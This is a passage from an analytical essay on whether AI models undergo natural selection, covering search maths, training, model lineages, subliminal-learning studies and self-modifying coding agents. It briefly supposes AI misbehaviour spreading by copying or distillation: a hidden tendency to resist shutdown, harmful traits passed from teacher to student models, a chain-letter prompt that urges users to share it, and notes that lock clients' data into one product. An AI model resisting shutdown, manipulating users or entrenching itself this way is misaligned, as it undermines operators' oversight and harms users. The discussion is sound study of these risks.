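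If the letters must come right in a fixed order, each takes an average of 1/p steps, so the whole phrase takes about L/p. The exact average is L/p − (L − 1), which is slightly lower because two or more letters sometimes come right in the same step. If the letters can come right in any order, the search is faster because every wrong wheel can come right at any step. With d wheels still wrong, the next success takes about 1/(dp) steps. Adding up these waits from d = L to d = 1 gives about (ln L + γ)/p, where ln is the natural logarithm and γ ≈ 0.577.

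For Dawkins's 23-letter phrase, b is 26. Suppose each step takes one second and every wrong wheel changes at each step, so μ is 1 and p is 1/26.

| Search | Expected number of steps | Time for 23 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | b^L | About 10²⁵ years |
| Cumulative, in a fixed order | L/p − (L − 1) | 576 seconds, or just under 10 minutes |
| Cumulative, in any order | About (ln L + γ)/p | About 97 seconds |

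Arthur's own figure of about ten minutes is for the slower cumulative search, which he treats as the worst feasible case. He illustrates the two cumulative searches with Lewis Carroll's puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed, four changes are enough. If every step must be a real word, the player has to go through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, and for some pairs of words there may be no path. The stricter rule applies to an AI system in use, because each intermediate version has to work well enough for its operator to keep it running.

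The starting point also matters. If 21 of the 23 letters are already right and stay right, random guessing will find the last two in an average of 676 (26²) tries, which takes about 11 minutes. A model that has already gained most of an ability in training might therefore acquire the rest by chance, with little or no cumulative selection.

So far the right letters have never changed. Arthur next lets each of them change with probability ν at every step. For a search in any order, he estimates that the target remains within reach only while ν is no more than

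ν_c = μ / ((b − 1)(L − 1))

For the 23-letter phrase, this means that a right letter can change only about once in 550 steps, while wrong letters change at every step. For a search in a fixed order, Arthur gives a threshold of b/((b − 1)(L + 1)), or about 4.3 per cent, which looks too high. At that rate, a completed phrase would lose at least one letter in about 62 per cent of steps. Each loss would also undo every letter after it, and each of those letters takes about 26 steps to recover.

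The formula for the search in any order also shows that slow change alone is not enough. If right and wrong letters change equally often, each wheel shows the right letter only one time in 26 in the long run, however slow the changes are. Something has to keep the useful features in place while the others go on changing. In the lock, a rule that depends on knowing the target does this. In a breeding population, individuals with the useful feature leave more copies of it. A single AI system has no such mechanism by default, and having survived so far does not give it one.

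### Whether training a neural network fits the recipe

Arthur offers machine learning as one of his positive examples. A neural network turns inputs into predictions, and a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the required answers. Call the loss J and the network's current set of weights s. Training by stochastic gradient descent repeats the update

s → s − η∇J

The gradient, ∇J, measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Training is "stochastic" because each step calculates the gradient from a random sample of the training data.

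Arthur treats the network as the entity and the weights as its features. The updates supply random variation. States with a high loss produce large gradients and soon change, while states near the best one produce small gradients and last longer. The learning rate keeps the variation below the error threshold.

The first of these matches is doubtful. A wheel on the lock turns to a letter without regard to the target, so 25 of every 26 turns are wasted. A gradient step follows a direction calculated to reduce the loss. Only the choice of data is random, and training can work without that randomness. For example, if a network has a single weight w and a loss of w², the gradient is 2w, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step multiplies w by 0.8. Starting from 1, the weight falls to about 0.11 in ten steps and the loss to about 0.01. This network improves without any random variation, whereas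 the lock search would end if the wheels stopped turning at random.

Arthur himself says that learning French is not cumulative selection, because nobody learns it by talking gibberish to French people until they reply. The same reasoning excludes gradient descent, which is at least as directed as learning French. A training method would count as cumulative selection if it made small random changes to the weights, measured the loss, and undid any change that raised it. Some optimisation methods work roughly this way.

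A small gradient is a better match for persistence, because it means the weights will stay near their present values for a while, but the gradient can be small even where the loss is high. If the loss is (w² − 1)², for example, the gradient is zero at w = 1, where the loss is zero, and also at w = 0, where the loss is 1. A weight at exactly 0 would stay there until a slight push dislodged it. Real networks can also linger on broad flat regions where the loss is high. Developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes every state last longer, good or bad.

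The error threshold has the clearest counterpart. In the one-weight example with a loss of w², a learning rate of 1.1 multiplies w by −1.2 at each step, so the weight overshoots the best value by more each time and the network gets worse without limit.

The larger problem for premise 2 is that the states that last in training are those with a low loss on whatever objective the developer has chosen. If the developer trains a model to end its own process when an operator tells it to, the weights that make it obey promptly will have the lowest loss and change least. Those weights last because the model shuts down on request. A high loss only causes larger changes to the weights, and the network continues to exist. Training might still give a model motives for self-preservation, but they would come from what the developer rewarded, not from some networks outlasting others.

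### One system that stays in service

The recipe fits more naturally once a system is in use. Suppose a firm runs an AI assistant for several years, and the assistant keeps a file of notes on how to do its work and consults them before each task. The assistant is the entity, the notes are its features, and the contents of the file are its state. Any prompts, tools or weights that the firm changes are also features.

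Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, would not treat this as selection for persistence. They apply the idea to cases where many configurations exist at once and can be compared, such as tumours or microbial communities. They say that it does not suit unique entities or the successive states of one system, which are the cases Arthur's recipe covers, and that cumulative change is limited when nothing grows or reproduces.

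Part of the disagreement is about what there is to compare. A single assistant has no rivals, but its operator can compare it with its own past. If the operator restores last week's notes whenever the new ones cause complaints, and otherwise keeps the new ones, useful features stay in place while others change. This is cumulative selection on a single system, and nothing in the assistant needs to reproduce.

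Suppose the notes cover 20 habits, each with ten possible versions, one of which works best. Every week the assistant rewrites each habit that is not yet right, choosing a version at random, so p is 1/10. If the assistant can get the habits right in any order, getting all 20 right takes about 36 weeks on average. If each habit depends on the one before, it takes 181 weeks, or about three and a half years. Trying whole sets of habits at random would take 10²⁰ weeks.

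The assistant must also keep the good habits it has found. The formula for the error threshold gives 1 in 171, so each good habit can safely change about once in 171 weeks. Suppose the assistant shortens its notes every week to save space and in doing so rewrites 2 per cent of the good habits at random. That is more than three times the threshold, and all 20 habits will be right only about 4 per cent of the time, though on average about 17 will be right. Above the threshold, a complete set is hard to keep, but a system can still do much better than one that changes blindly. An update to the underlying model could do more damage, since it might change how the assistant responds to all of its notes at once.

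The assistant may also not last long enough. Arthur assumes that his entity does not go extinct during the search, although he acknowledges that some variations can end it. The firm may switch the assistant off, delete its notes or replace it with a product that cannot read them. A change to the notes could also lead the assistant to make a mistake so serious that the firm withdraws it. If the chance of such an event is 1 per cent each week, the assistant has about a 71 per cent chance of completing its 20 habits when they can come in any order, and about an 18 per cent chance when they must come in sequence.

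A firm with 1,000 separate assistants would expect about 180 to get there even in sequence. This is close to Doolittle's description of a shrinking stock in which some survivors have improved. It also shows how his account and Arthur's fit together, since the large stock protects against early endings while the retained notes let improvements accumulate. Without the notes, a thousand assistants would do little better than one, because the number of random tries needed is so large.

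The habits in these calculations need not help the assistant itself survive. The operator decides which notes to restore, so the notes that last are those the operator likes or never looks at. Notes that made the assistant faster at its work would usually last. A note that led it to store client records in a format no other product could read might also last, if nobody checked the file until the firm tried to change supplier.

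## Systems that are copied by others

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor answers the objection that machines cannot evolve because they cannot reproduce. He argues that red clover has a reproductive system even though it sets seed only if a bumblebee carries pollen from one flower to another. He counts the bee as part of that system, and thinks that people who build machines could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. Premise 3 similarly claims that AI systems may meet the conditions for natural selection because others copy them.

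Butler was right that red clover depends on bumblebees to reproduce. In New Zealand it set little seed until settlers brought in English bumblebees in 1885. His comparison of bees to the engineers who build machines is weaker on inheritance. A bee moves pollen, but the parent plants supply the genes, so the seedlings resemble their parents whatever the bee does. An engineer who built a steam engine in 1872 worked from drawings and could change any part of the design, so the new engine resembled earlier ones only as far as the engineer wished.

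AI models are more like clover in this respect than steam engines were. A company can copy a model's weights without knowing why the model behaves as it does, and the copy will behave the same way.

### Viruses, oranges and mules

A virus cannot copy its genes by itself. It enters a cell, and the cell makes the copies, with occasional errors that later copies inherit. Some of these errors help the virus enter cells or escape the immune system, so selection acts strongly on viruses, and new strains of influenza appear constantly.

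Navel oranges have no seeds, so growers graft cuttings from one tree onto the roots of another. A mutation in a single bud can change the fruit on the branch that grows from it, and trees grafted from that branch bear the same fruit. The pink-fleshed Cara Cara orange began this way on a tree in Venezuela in the 1970s. Growers liked it and planted more. Selection acts on seedless oranges even though the trees do not copy themselves, because the variants that growers graft more frequently become more common.

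Mules are almost always sterile, so breeders produce each one by crossing a donkey with a horse. A strong mule leaves no offspring to inherit its strength, but a breeder may mate the same donkey again because its last mule was good. Selection then acts on the donkeys and horses, because the breeder uses the mule only to judge its parents.

If a developer fine-tunes a model's old weights, quirks in them can pass to the next version, as the colour of an orange tree's fruit passes to a tree grafted from it. If the developer instead deletes the weights and trains a new model from scratch, the old model is like a mule, which breeders produce from a horse and a donkey rather than from other mules. The developer reuses the training methods, and the old model is only evidence that they worked. Anything that arose by chance in the old training run is lost, unless the new training data happen to contain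 it.

### Active and passive replicators

The blog post *Darwin's LLMs* describes AI models as replicators in Dawkins's sense, or as things that contain replicators, but adds that not all replicators lead to natural selection. For example, people may copy a file whose contents do not affect how often they copy it.

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins distinguished active replicators, which influence their own chance of being copied, from passive ones, which do not. One of his examples is a photocopied sheet of paper. On this view the sheet is active, even though a machine does the copying, because people photocopy some sheets more than others for what is written on them, and then copy the copies. As an example of a passive replicator, Dawkins suggested a stretch of DNA that the cell never reads, though he was not certain that it was passive.

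The same AI model can be active in one setting and passive in another. A company that backs up its whole disk every night copies good and useless models equally often. If customers choose which model to download, differences between the models affect how often each one is copied. The difference can be a simple one, such as a model being small enough to fit on a phone.

Dawkins also distinguished germ-line replicators, which could be the ancestors of an indefinitely long line of copies, from dead-end replicators, which could not. The genes in a skin cell are dead-end replicators because, although they are copied whenever the cell divides, none of the copies reaches a child. The copies of a model that answer customers' questions are usually dead ends too, because the developer makes the next version from a stored file.

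Peter Godfrey-Smith reached a similar position in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, where he distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A bacterium is a simple reproducer, because it has the machinery to make another bacterium. A collective reproducer, such as an oak or a person, has parts that can also reproduce. Viruses and chromosomes are scaffolded reproducers, which depend on elaborate machinery outside themselves but still have parents and offspring. An AI model fits this last description, and its scaffolding includes computers, training software and the people who decide to use them.

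Godfrey-Smith does not think scaffolded reproduction rules out selection, but he asks how far differences in reproduction depend on the reproducers' own traits. If those differences depend instead on luck, location, or the size of a maker's sales force, the population is a poor example of a Darwinian one.

### How a trait gets from one model to another

An orange tree passes on its traits only through grafting, while AI models pass on theirs in at least five ways. Some of these preserve much more than others.

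| Channel | Who copies | How faithfully | How the model's behaviour affects the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The developer, or anyone who can download the file | Exactly | People run more copies of models they find useful |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, a customer or a hobbyist | Exactly at first, followed by deliberate changes | People choose which model to build on |
| Training on another model's outputs | The same developer or a rival | Partly, and best between closely related models | Developers choose a teacher for the quality or price of its outputs |
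| Text about a model in later training data | Writers and users, then whoever gathers the text | Poorly | People write more about striking behaviour, good or bad |
| Prompts that users pass on | Users, or programs that they run | The wording exactly, the behaviour only as far as the next model allows | Users share prompts whose results they like |

Copying weights exactly gives perfect heredity but adds no new variation. Copying alone can make one existing model more common than another, and unlike filtering by survival, it can do so while the total number of systems grows. Fine-tuning adds variation, most of it deliberate. Traits that fine-tuning does not change are inherited, including those nobody has noticed.

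Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of large models. It doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so a trait can pass from one company's models to another's. The student usually learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of task in the training data, but it is harder to predict what else it will learn.

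Later models can be trained on text about an earlier model, even if nobody chose to copy that model. In February 2023, *The New York Times* printed a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, declared its love for a columnist. Microsoft soon limited the length of the chatbot's conversations, but the transcript stayed on the web, where anyone gathering news articles for training could collect it. Bad behaviour may spread faster than good this way, because people write about it more. But later models may learn only to describe how Sydney talked, without talking that way to their own users.

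Selection can act on prompts without any training or change to the underlying model. A user who likes a persona can send its prompt to a friend, who edits it and sends it on. The edits supply variation, the copied wording supplies heredity, and users pass on some versions more than others. A prompt containing an instruction for the model to ask users to share it could spread like a chain letter, even among users who get little from it.

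### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models for others to download and modify. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) gathered the records of 1.86 million models on the site. Many records list the model that a new one was made from, and the researchers used these links to draw family trees.

One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives in five generations. Of the IBM model's 18 direct children, 13 are quantisations, which store the weights at lower precision to save space, and five are fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. In the data as a whole, quantisations are far less likely to have descendants than fine-tuned models. Most quantised models are dead ends in Dawkins's sense, though people may download them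 many times.

Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing models' metadata, such as licence, languages and task, and their "model cards", which are pages of documentation. Their main measure counts the terms that two models' descriptions share and gives more weight to rare ones. Models in the same family were more alike than pairs drawn at random, but siblings, fine-tuned from the same parent, were more like each other than like their parent.

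If the changes were random, siblings would usually differ more from each other than from their parent. Suppose a parent's description has ten entries and each child changes two at random. Each child then differs from its parent in two entries, and two siblings usually differ from each other in three or four. But if every child changes the same two entries in the same way, the siblings match exactly, and each still differs from the parent in two. Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models in characteristic directions.

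The licences show this most clearly. The child model had a different licence from its parent in 15 per cent of 320,065 pairs. The researchers put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84 per cent of the changes ran in the same direction, broadly from commercial and restrictive licences to permissive ones. The model's task changed in 23 per cent of pairs. Child models also supported fewer languages, mostly ended up with English, and had model cards about half as long as their parents'.

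In the earlier numerical example, a trait with a fitness of 1.2 against 0.8 held its share only if five in six successors (about 83 per cent) kept it. On average, 85 per cent of children keep their parent's licence, which would be just enough, and 77 per cent keep their parent's task, which would be too few.

However, people assign licences to models, and the study did not compare the models' behaviour or weights. Software accounts for some of the resemblance. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with wording that marks the cards as automatically generated, so two siblings made with the same tool may have similar cards even if they behave differently.

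The trees also show that some models have far more children than others, which selection requires, but they do not show that a model's traits explain the difference. The shift in licences comes from comparing parents with their own children, and it would look the same if every model had exactly three children. It therefore belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that markets and developers' habits push models in these directions. Evidence of selection would have to show, for example, that permissively licensed models have more children than otherwise similar models released in the same month by equally well-known makers.

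### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

Experimenters can follow behaviour more directly because they choose the earlier model's traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 a liking for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers and asked it for its favourite animal.

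*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give the first model, called the teacher, a written instruction that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the marks between them. The researchers then fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about the animal.

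According to the Spanish news agency EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, the student of the owl-loving teacher named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite animal. Students trained on numbers from teachers with harmful tendencies also encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

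The comparison with the second student matters more than the 60 per cent. In a preliminary research note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals using random numbers that no teacher had produced. They trained each model on the same lists but left selected numbers out of the calculation that adjusts its weights. A change of preference after training on numbers therefore does not show that the preference came from another model. The owl experiment is better evidence because both students learned from a model's numbers, but only one had a teacher that liked owls.

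Researchers dispute how reliable this inheritance is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Using Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, they found that a preference passed on only if this added set was neither too small nor too large, and that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing text placed before a conversation. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in about 13 per cent with no system prompt, close to the 9 per cent before any fine-tuning.

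Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did obtain the effect while training all the weights of Pythia, a much smaller model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. They also tested how closely related the teacher and student had to be. When both began as the same model, 97 per cent of students ended with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had started training from different random weights and seen their data in a different order, only 19 per cent of students did so, typically by less than one point. EFE likewise reports that the original effect appeared mainly between models with a common origin.

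A teacher's preference also does not fully predict what its students learn. In another set of experiments, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on invented documents. First-person documents gave the teacher a stronger preference than third-person documents did, but its students acquired a weaker one. The models that were best at passing on a preference were also not always good at acquiring one, which would matter if each student later became a teacher.

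The experiments show a kind of heredity between closely related models, in which a teacher can pass on traits that a person reading the training data would not find. They do not involve selection, because the researchers decided how many students each teacher would have, and a teacher's preference for owls did not affect that number.

Suppose half of all teachers like owls and every teacher trains the same number of students. If students of owl-loving teachers name the owl 60 per cent of the time and other students 12 per cent, roughly as in the original experiment, the average is 36 per cent. Now suppose the owl-loving teachers happen to be better at mathematics, so developers use each of them three times as often. The average rises to 48 per cent. The extra 12 points come from differences in copying, although no developer wanted a model that liked owls or even knew that the teachers did.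 Biologists call the same effect hitchhiking when a neutral gene spreads because it lies close to a useful one.

### AI as something that people inherit

Butler's bee and clover have separate offspring. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, published in *Comptes Rendus Biologies*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) asks whether people and AI could instead come to reproduce as a unit. He considers two ways this might happen. AI systems that replicate by themselves might form partnerships with people, much as two microbes once merged to form the ancestor of our cells. Or children might receive AI systems derived from the ones their parents used. Some rule would have to reliably pass the AI from parents to children, but the AI would not need to enter anyone's genes.

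If such pairs varied and some left more descendants than others, selection could act on the pair. The human need not be the dominant partner. Rainey compares the possible outcome to mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and now supply energy to cells that the nucleus controls. He also suggests that something similar could happen with businesses, which compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work with it, producing a second firm much like the first.

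Rainey presents all this as speculation, and it does not describe families today. Parents hand down phones, accounts and settings, but most children soon replace them with newer products. A teenager's AI assistant probably resembles other teenagers' assistants more than anything the teenager's parents used at the same age. Selection on person and assistant as a pair would require children's assistants to keep resembling their parents' over many generations, but a human generation lasts about 25 years and developers replace their models within a year or two.

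### Descent or mere persistence

Rainey puts today's large language models in another category, which he calls "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update these systems, and each update keeps earlier improvements, but in his view nothing reproduces. If he is right, premise 3 does not apply to these systems, and anyone who expects them to adapt through selection would have to rely on something like premise 2.

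His description suits a service whose developer overwrites the old model with every update, but it suits the models on Hugging Face less well. Granite 3.1 was still available after people had made 146 other models from it, and many of these existed at the same time with different weights. A single persisting thing cannot be in two different states at once, so it is more natural to call these models descendants. Large developers also make several models from one base, such as a fast version and a more capable one, and may keep the base for later use.

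A system can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions without copying itself. Orange trees do so when growers propagate them, and a file of weights can do so when people copy it. A model falls outside the conditions only if nobody makes anything from it. For example, a hospital might train a model to sort one archive of X-rays, then delete the weights and never use the method again.

Most commercial models contribute to later ones, but selection does not necessarily favour the traits they pass on. Skill at writing code can pass from one version to the next, and people build more often on models that have it. A tendency to resist shutdown might also pass on, perhaps unnoticed, like the liking for owls. Selection would spread that tendency only if it led people to copy the model more often, or if it happened to accompany a trait they wanted.

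## How strong selection is when successors are designed

Premise 4 requires selection to have a large enough effect to matter beside deliberate design, even where people spread a model's traits by copying it. Perry Metzger once compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. He thought selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) by asking how much pressure there would be.

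### Corporations and bankruptcy

Corporations compete for limited resources, sometimes fail and occasionally produce spin-offs, so they seem to fit Metzger's description. Yudkowsky objects that a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, because much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, and a chief executive cannot be copied into the new firm. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, the effects of selection can build up over only about that many.

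Suppose, for example, that the correlation between parent and offspring is 0.5, and that each generation depends only on the one before. After four generations the correlation is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. DNA does far better, with roughly one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage therefore has time to spread through a population, which Yudkowsky puts at 768 generations, and a second gene that depends on the first can then begin to spread. (The figure matches a standard approximation, 2 ln(N)/s, for a population N of 100,000 and an advantage s of 0.03.)

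Yudkowsky compares the contributions of selection and design in bits. A test that half the candidates fail supplies one bit, and a test that nine in ten fail supplies about 3.3. A company's founders may contribute a thousand bits of design at once, while selection through bankruptcy later adds only a handful. A thousand bits is not much design, since 125 characters of computer text take up that much storage. Selection has to explain nearly all the complexity in nature because, as Boudry and Friederich note, it is the only known natural mechanism that produces any.

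A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay points out that selection can matter without building anything complex. The reader imagines self-replicating nanobots with a circuit that stops them replicating. If one mutant's offspring lack a working circuit, its descendants could multiply without limit after a single step of selection. The point applies more strongly to AI, because training can supply the complex behaviour. If a developer has trained two versions and only one reliably accepts shutdown, one bit of selection is enough to determine which version spreads.

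### Applying the requirements to model lines

Yudkowsky lists seven properties that together would let selection produce complex adaptations. Lines of AI models have some of these properties to a much greater degree than corporations do.

| Requirement | Corporations | AI model lines |
|---|---|---|
| Things that replicate | Occasional spin-offs | People copy and fine-tune models constantly |
| Substantial variation in traits | Yes | Yes, though exact copies add none |
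| Substantial variation in reproduction | Some, but few firms have spin-offs at all | Yes; a few models have many derivatives and many have none |
| A lasting link between traits and reproduction | Weak, because markets change | Uncertain, because benchmarks, prices and tastes change |
| Faithful inheritance over many generations | Poor | Exact for copied weights, less certain for retrained models |
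| Frequent replacement of much of the population | Slow | Fast; developers often replace models within a year or two |
| Many generations | At most about ten | Few in commercial lines, more in automated experiments |

AI models differ most clearly from companies in inheritance, where they are closer to DNA. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them through a thousand generations without an error, while nobody can copy a company's chief executive.

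Exact copying can also prevent evolution, Yudkowsky argues. If a nanodevice encrypts its building instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles them all, every working copy is identical and there are no differences for selection to act on. Errors could still pass from device to device outside the instructions, as with prions, but he doubts that they would matter much. In his example, a device with a helpful error copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000, an advantage of one part in a hundred million. In AI, notes or prompts could similarly pass between instances outside the weights, and these could have much larger effects. A persona that users enjoy might easily spread twice as fast as one that bores them.

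Fine-tuning restores variation by changing part of an exact copy. A corporation has no comparable way to keep 99 per cent of itself unchanged in a successor. A model trained from scratch is more like a corporate spin-off, because only methods and staff carry over.

The small number of generations is a more serious limit, though how serious also depends on the size of the differences in fitness. Suppose that 1 per cent of models have a trait with a 3 per cent advantage. After ten generations of perfect inheritance, their share is only about 1.3 per cent. If models with the trait have a fitness of 1.2 and the others 0.8, their share reaches about 37 per cent. Customers often abandon a worse model within months, so differences in fitness between AI models can be far larger than those between animals. Within a decade, selection could then change which existing traits are common, but ten generations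 would leave little time to build one complicated trait on another.

The link between a trait and reproduction would also have to last. The gene in Yudkowsky's example must remain useful for hundreds of generations. A model that spreads this year because it fits on a phone may lose that advantage once phones have more memory.

### Designed changes and blind ones

The comparison in bits assumes that people or machines design changes intelligently, whereas mutations arise blindly. Luria and Delbrück showed in 1943 that the mutations that make bacteria resistant to viruses occur independently of exposure to the viruses. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) adapts their idea to AI agents that revise their own code after failing at a task.

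*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes the system that produced the agents. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeatedly picks one as a parent, favouring agents with high benchmark scores and few children. A language model reads the record of one of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement. A coding agent, usually the parent, then implements the proposal to make a child, and the system tests the child on the benchmark.

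People wrote the rule for choosing parents, and it imposes strong selection. An agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c), where s is the fraction of tasks it solves, c is the number of children it already has, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If neither has children, an agent that solves half its tasks is therefore about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine children and the other still has none, they are about equally likely to be chosen.

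He tested whether each change was directed at the failure that prompted it. The system had picked that failure at random, so a directed change should repair it more often than the parent's other failures. Of 145 changes, 12 (8.3 per cent) repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate for other failures was 11.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to luck. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 10 percentage points, but it could have missed a small one.

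The system's instructions asked for general improvements, which partly explains this result. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let agents edit a range of lines without rewriting the whole file. A change that helps equally with every task is useful even though it doesn't target any one failure.

But the changes were not very useful on average. In the main run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, a typical change fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. A simulation of the run used changes whose average effect was zero and the system's own selection rules. The best agent had a median score of 0.51 across the simulated runs, compared with 0.50 for the best agent in the real run. In another run, every working child replaced its parent whatever its score, and the best score rose only from 0.20 to 0.233 in 80 rounds. The simulation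 takes its settings from the same runs, so it shows only that selection could account for the progress.

This is the best evidence for premise 4 so far, because the successors were designed and selection may still have accounted for most of the gain. However, design produced more working agents to select from than random mutation would have. 49 per cent of attempts produced a working agent, whereas random changes to the characters of a program would usually break it. When the original agent made all the changes instead, only 33 per cent worked, and the rate fell as its descendants became less like it.

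In a separate experiment, He found that some models do direct their changes. In the experiment, small language models revised written instructions for answering questions. Showing Qwen3-4B a particular failure raised the chance that it repaired that failure by 20 percentage points, compared with showing it a similar one. With Phi-4-mini, the gain was about 7 points and could have been due to chance.

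A change that targets a real failure can still make the whole system worse. In He's earlier experiment with Qwen, revisions to a sound set of instructions fixed the failed question shown to the reviser 52 per cent of the time, and other failed questions 27 per cent of the time. But overall accuracy fell by 19 points on average, because the revisions introduced far more errors than they fixed. When He planted faulty rules that caused many failures at once, similar revisions raised accuracy by 5.4 points. Design can therefore make the transmission term of the Price equation negative even when the designer responds to the right evidence.

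In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Bryson (2025) objects to any use of biological metaphors for engineered systems. She argues that people who build AI have a kind of responsibility for it that nobody has for true evolution. Her objection is about accountability and is compatible with He's results, because the people who wrote the rule for choosing parents are responsible for that rule however much of the later progress came from selection.

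### Harris's tree of programs

In He's experiments, people or fixed rules set up the editing. Harris asks what happens over the long run if AI programs design their own successors and people decide only which programs get computing power.

He begins with a standard model of biological evolution, in which mutations are small, random and reversible. Even there, the fittest type does not always win. Suppose fitness has a peak of height f_max and falls away on every side. Let ν be the ratio of the variance of mutations to the squared width of the peak, and let d be the number of traits. The population's long-run growth rate is then

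λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

With two traits, a peak of height 2 and ν = 0.5 gives a growth rate of 1.0. A peak of height 1.5 with ten times the squared width has ν = 0.05 and gives a growth rate of 1.2. The lower peak gives faster growth because most of its mutants remain viable, unlike most mutants from the taller, narrower peak. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments with viruses that support it.

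A self-designing program may produce a successor that has little in common with it, and there are so many possible programs that the same one would almost never appear twice. Harris therefore models programs as an endlessly branching tree.

1. A parent program m produces successor n with probability Qₙₘ. The probabilities for each parent add up to 1.
2. People allocate computing power to the successors of each program. The amount is the program's fitness, fₙ. The matrix F has these values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
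3. The list y(t) gives the abundance of every program in generation t. Multiplying by F scales each program's abundance by its fitness, and multiplying by Q divides the result among its successors, so y(t+1) = QF y(t).
4. Dividing each abundance by the total gives that program's share of the population.

To measure long-run success, Harris defines a *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the total abundance of its descendants after s generations. The lineage exponent is

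gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

In words, it is the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation over the long run, which equals the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness across generations. The limit does not always exist. For instance, if a lineage's fitness alternates between 1 and 2 for rapidly lengthening periods, the long-run average never settles.

A program's present fitness can be a poor guide to its lineage exponent. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its later descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have 1.5. After one generation A's lineage is twice as large as B's, but after three it is smaller, at 2 against 2.25. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that coding agents' benchmark performance similarly does not reliably indicate their potential for self-improvement. The paper proposes judging an agent by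 the combined performance of its descendants, which is a practical counterpart to the lineage exponent.

### A tree with two successors at every step

Harris illustrates the exponent with a binary tree. The first program has a fitness of 1, and every program produces each of two possible successors with probability one half. One successor, marked 1, is fitter than its parent, and the other, marked 0, is less fit by the same amount. The change is ½ in the first generation, ¼ in the second, and so on, halving each time. If bⱼ is the mark at the j-th step, a program in generation t has fitness

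fₙ = 1 + Σ (2bⱼ − 1)2⁻ʲ, summed from j = 1 to t

The first two successors therefore have fitness 1.5 and 0.5, and each begins with an abundance of 0.5. The fitter one contributes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to the next generation, and the other contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Three quarters of the second generation descend from the fitter program. Continuing the calculation gives these figures for later generations.

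| Generation | Average fitness | Share descended from the fitter first successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.45 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.55 | 96% |

On average, design adds nothing to this rise, because one of each program's two successors is as far above it as the other is below it. All the improvement comes from selection, as in the simulation by He.

The lineage exponent in this tree is gₙ = fₙ + 2⁻ᵗ, which is the upper limit of fitness among the program's descendants. The first program has an exponent of 2 (1 + 1). Its successor marked 1 also has an exponent of 2 (1.5 + 0.5), but the one marked 0 has an exponent of only 1. The program marked 1 and then 0 has a fitness of 1.25, higher than that of the first program, but its exponent is only 1.5, so its descendants' share eventually falls to nothing. Only programs with no 0 in their history have lasting descendants.

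Harris proves that a descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects its best branches. When all the exponents exist, long-run evolution therefore eliminates branches whose exponents have fallen below those of the best branches.

### When fitness rises

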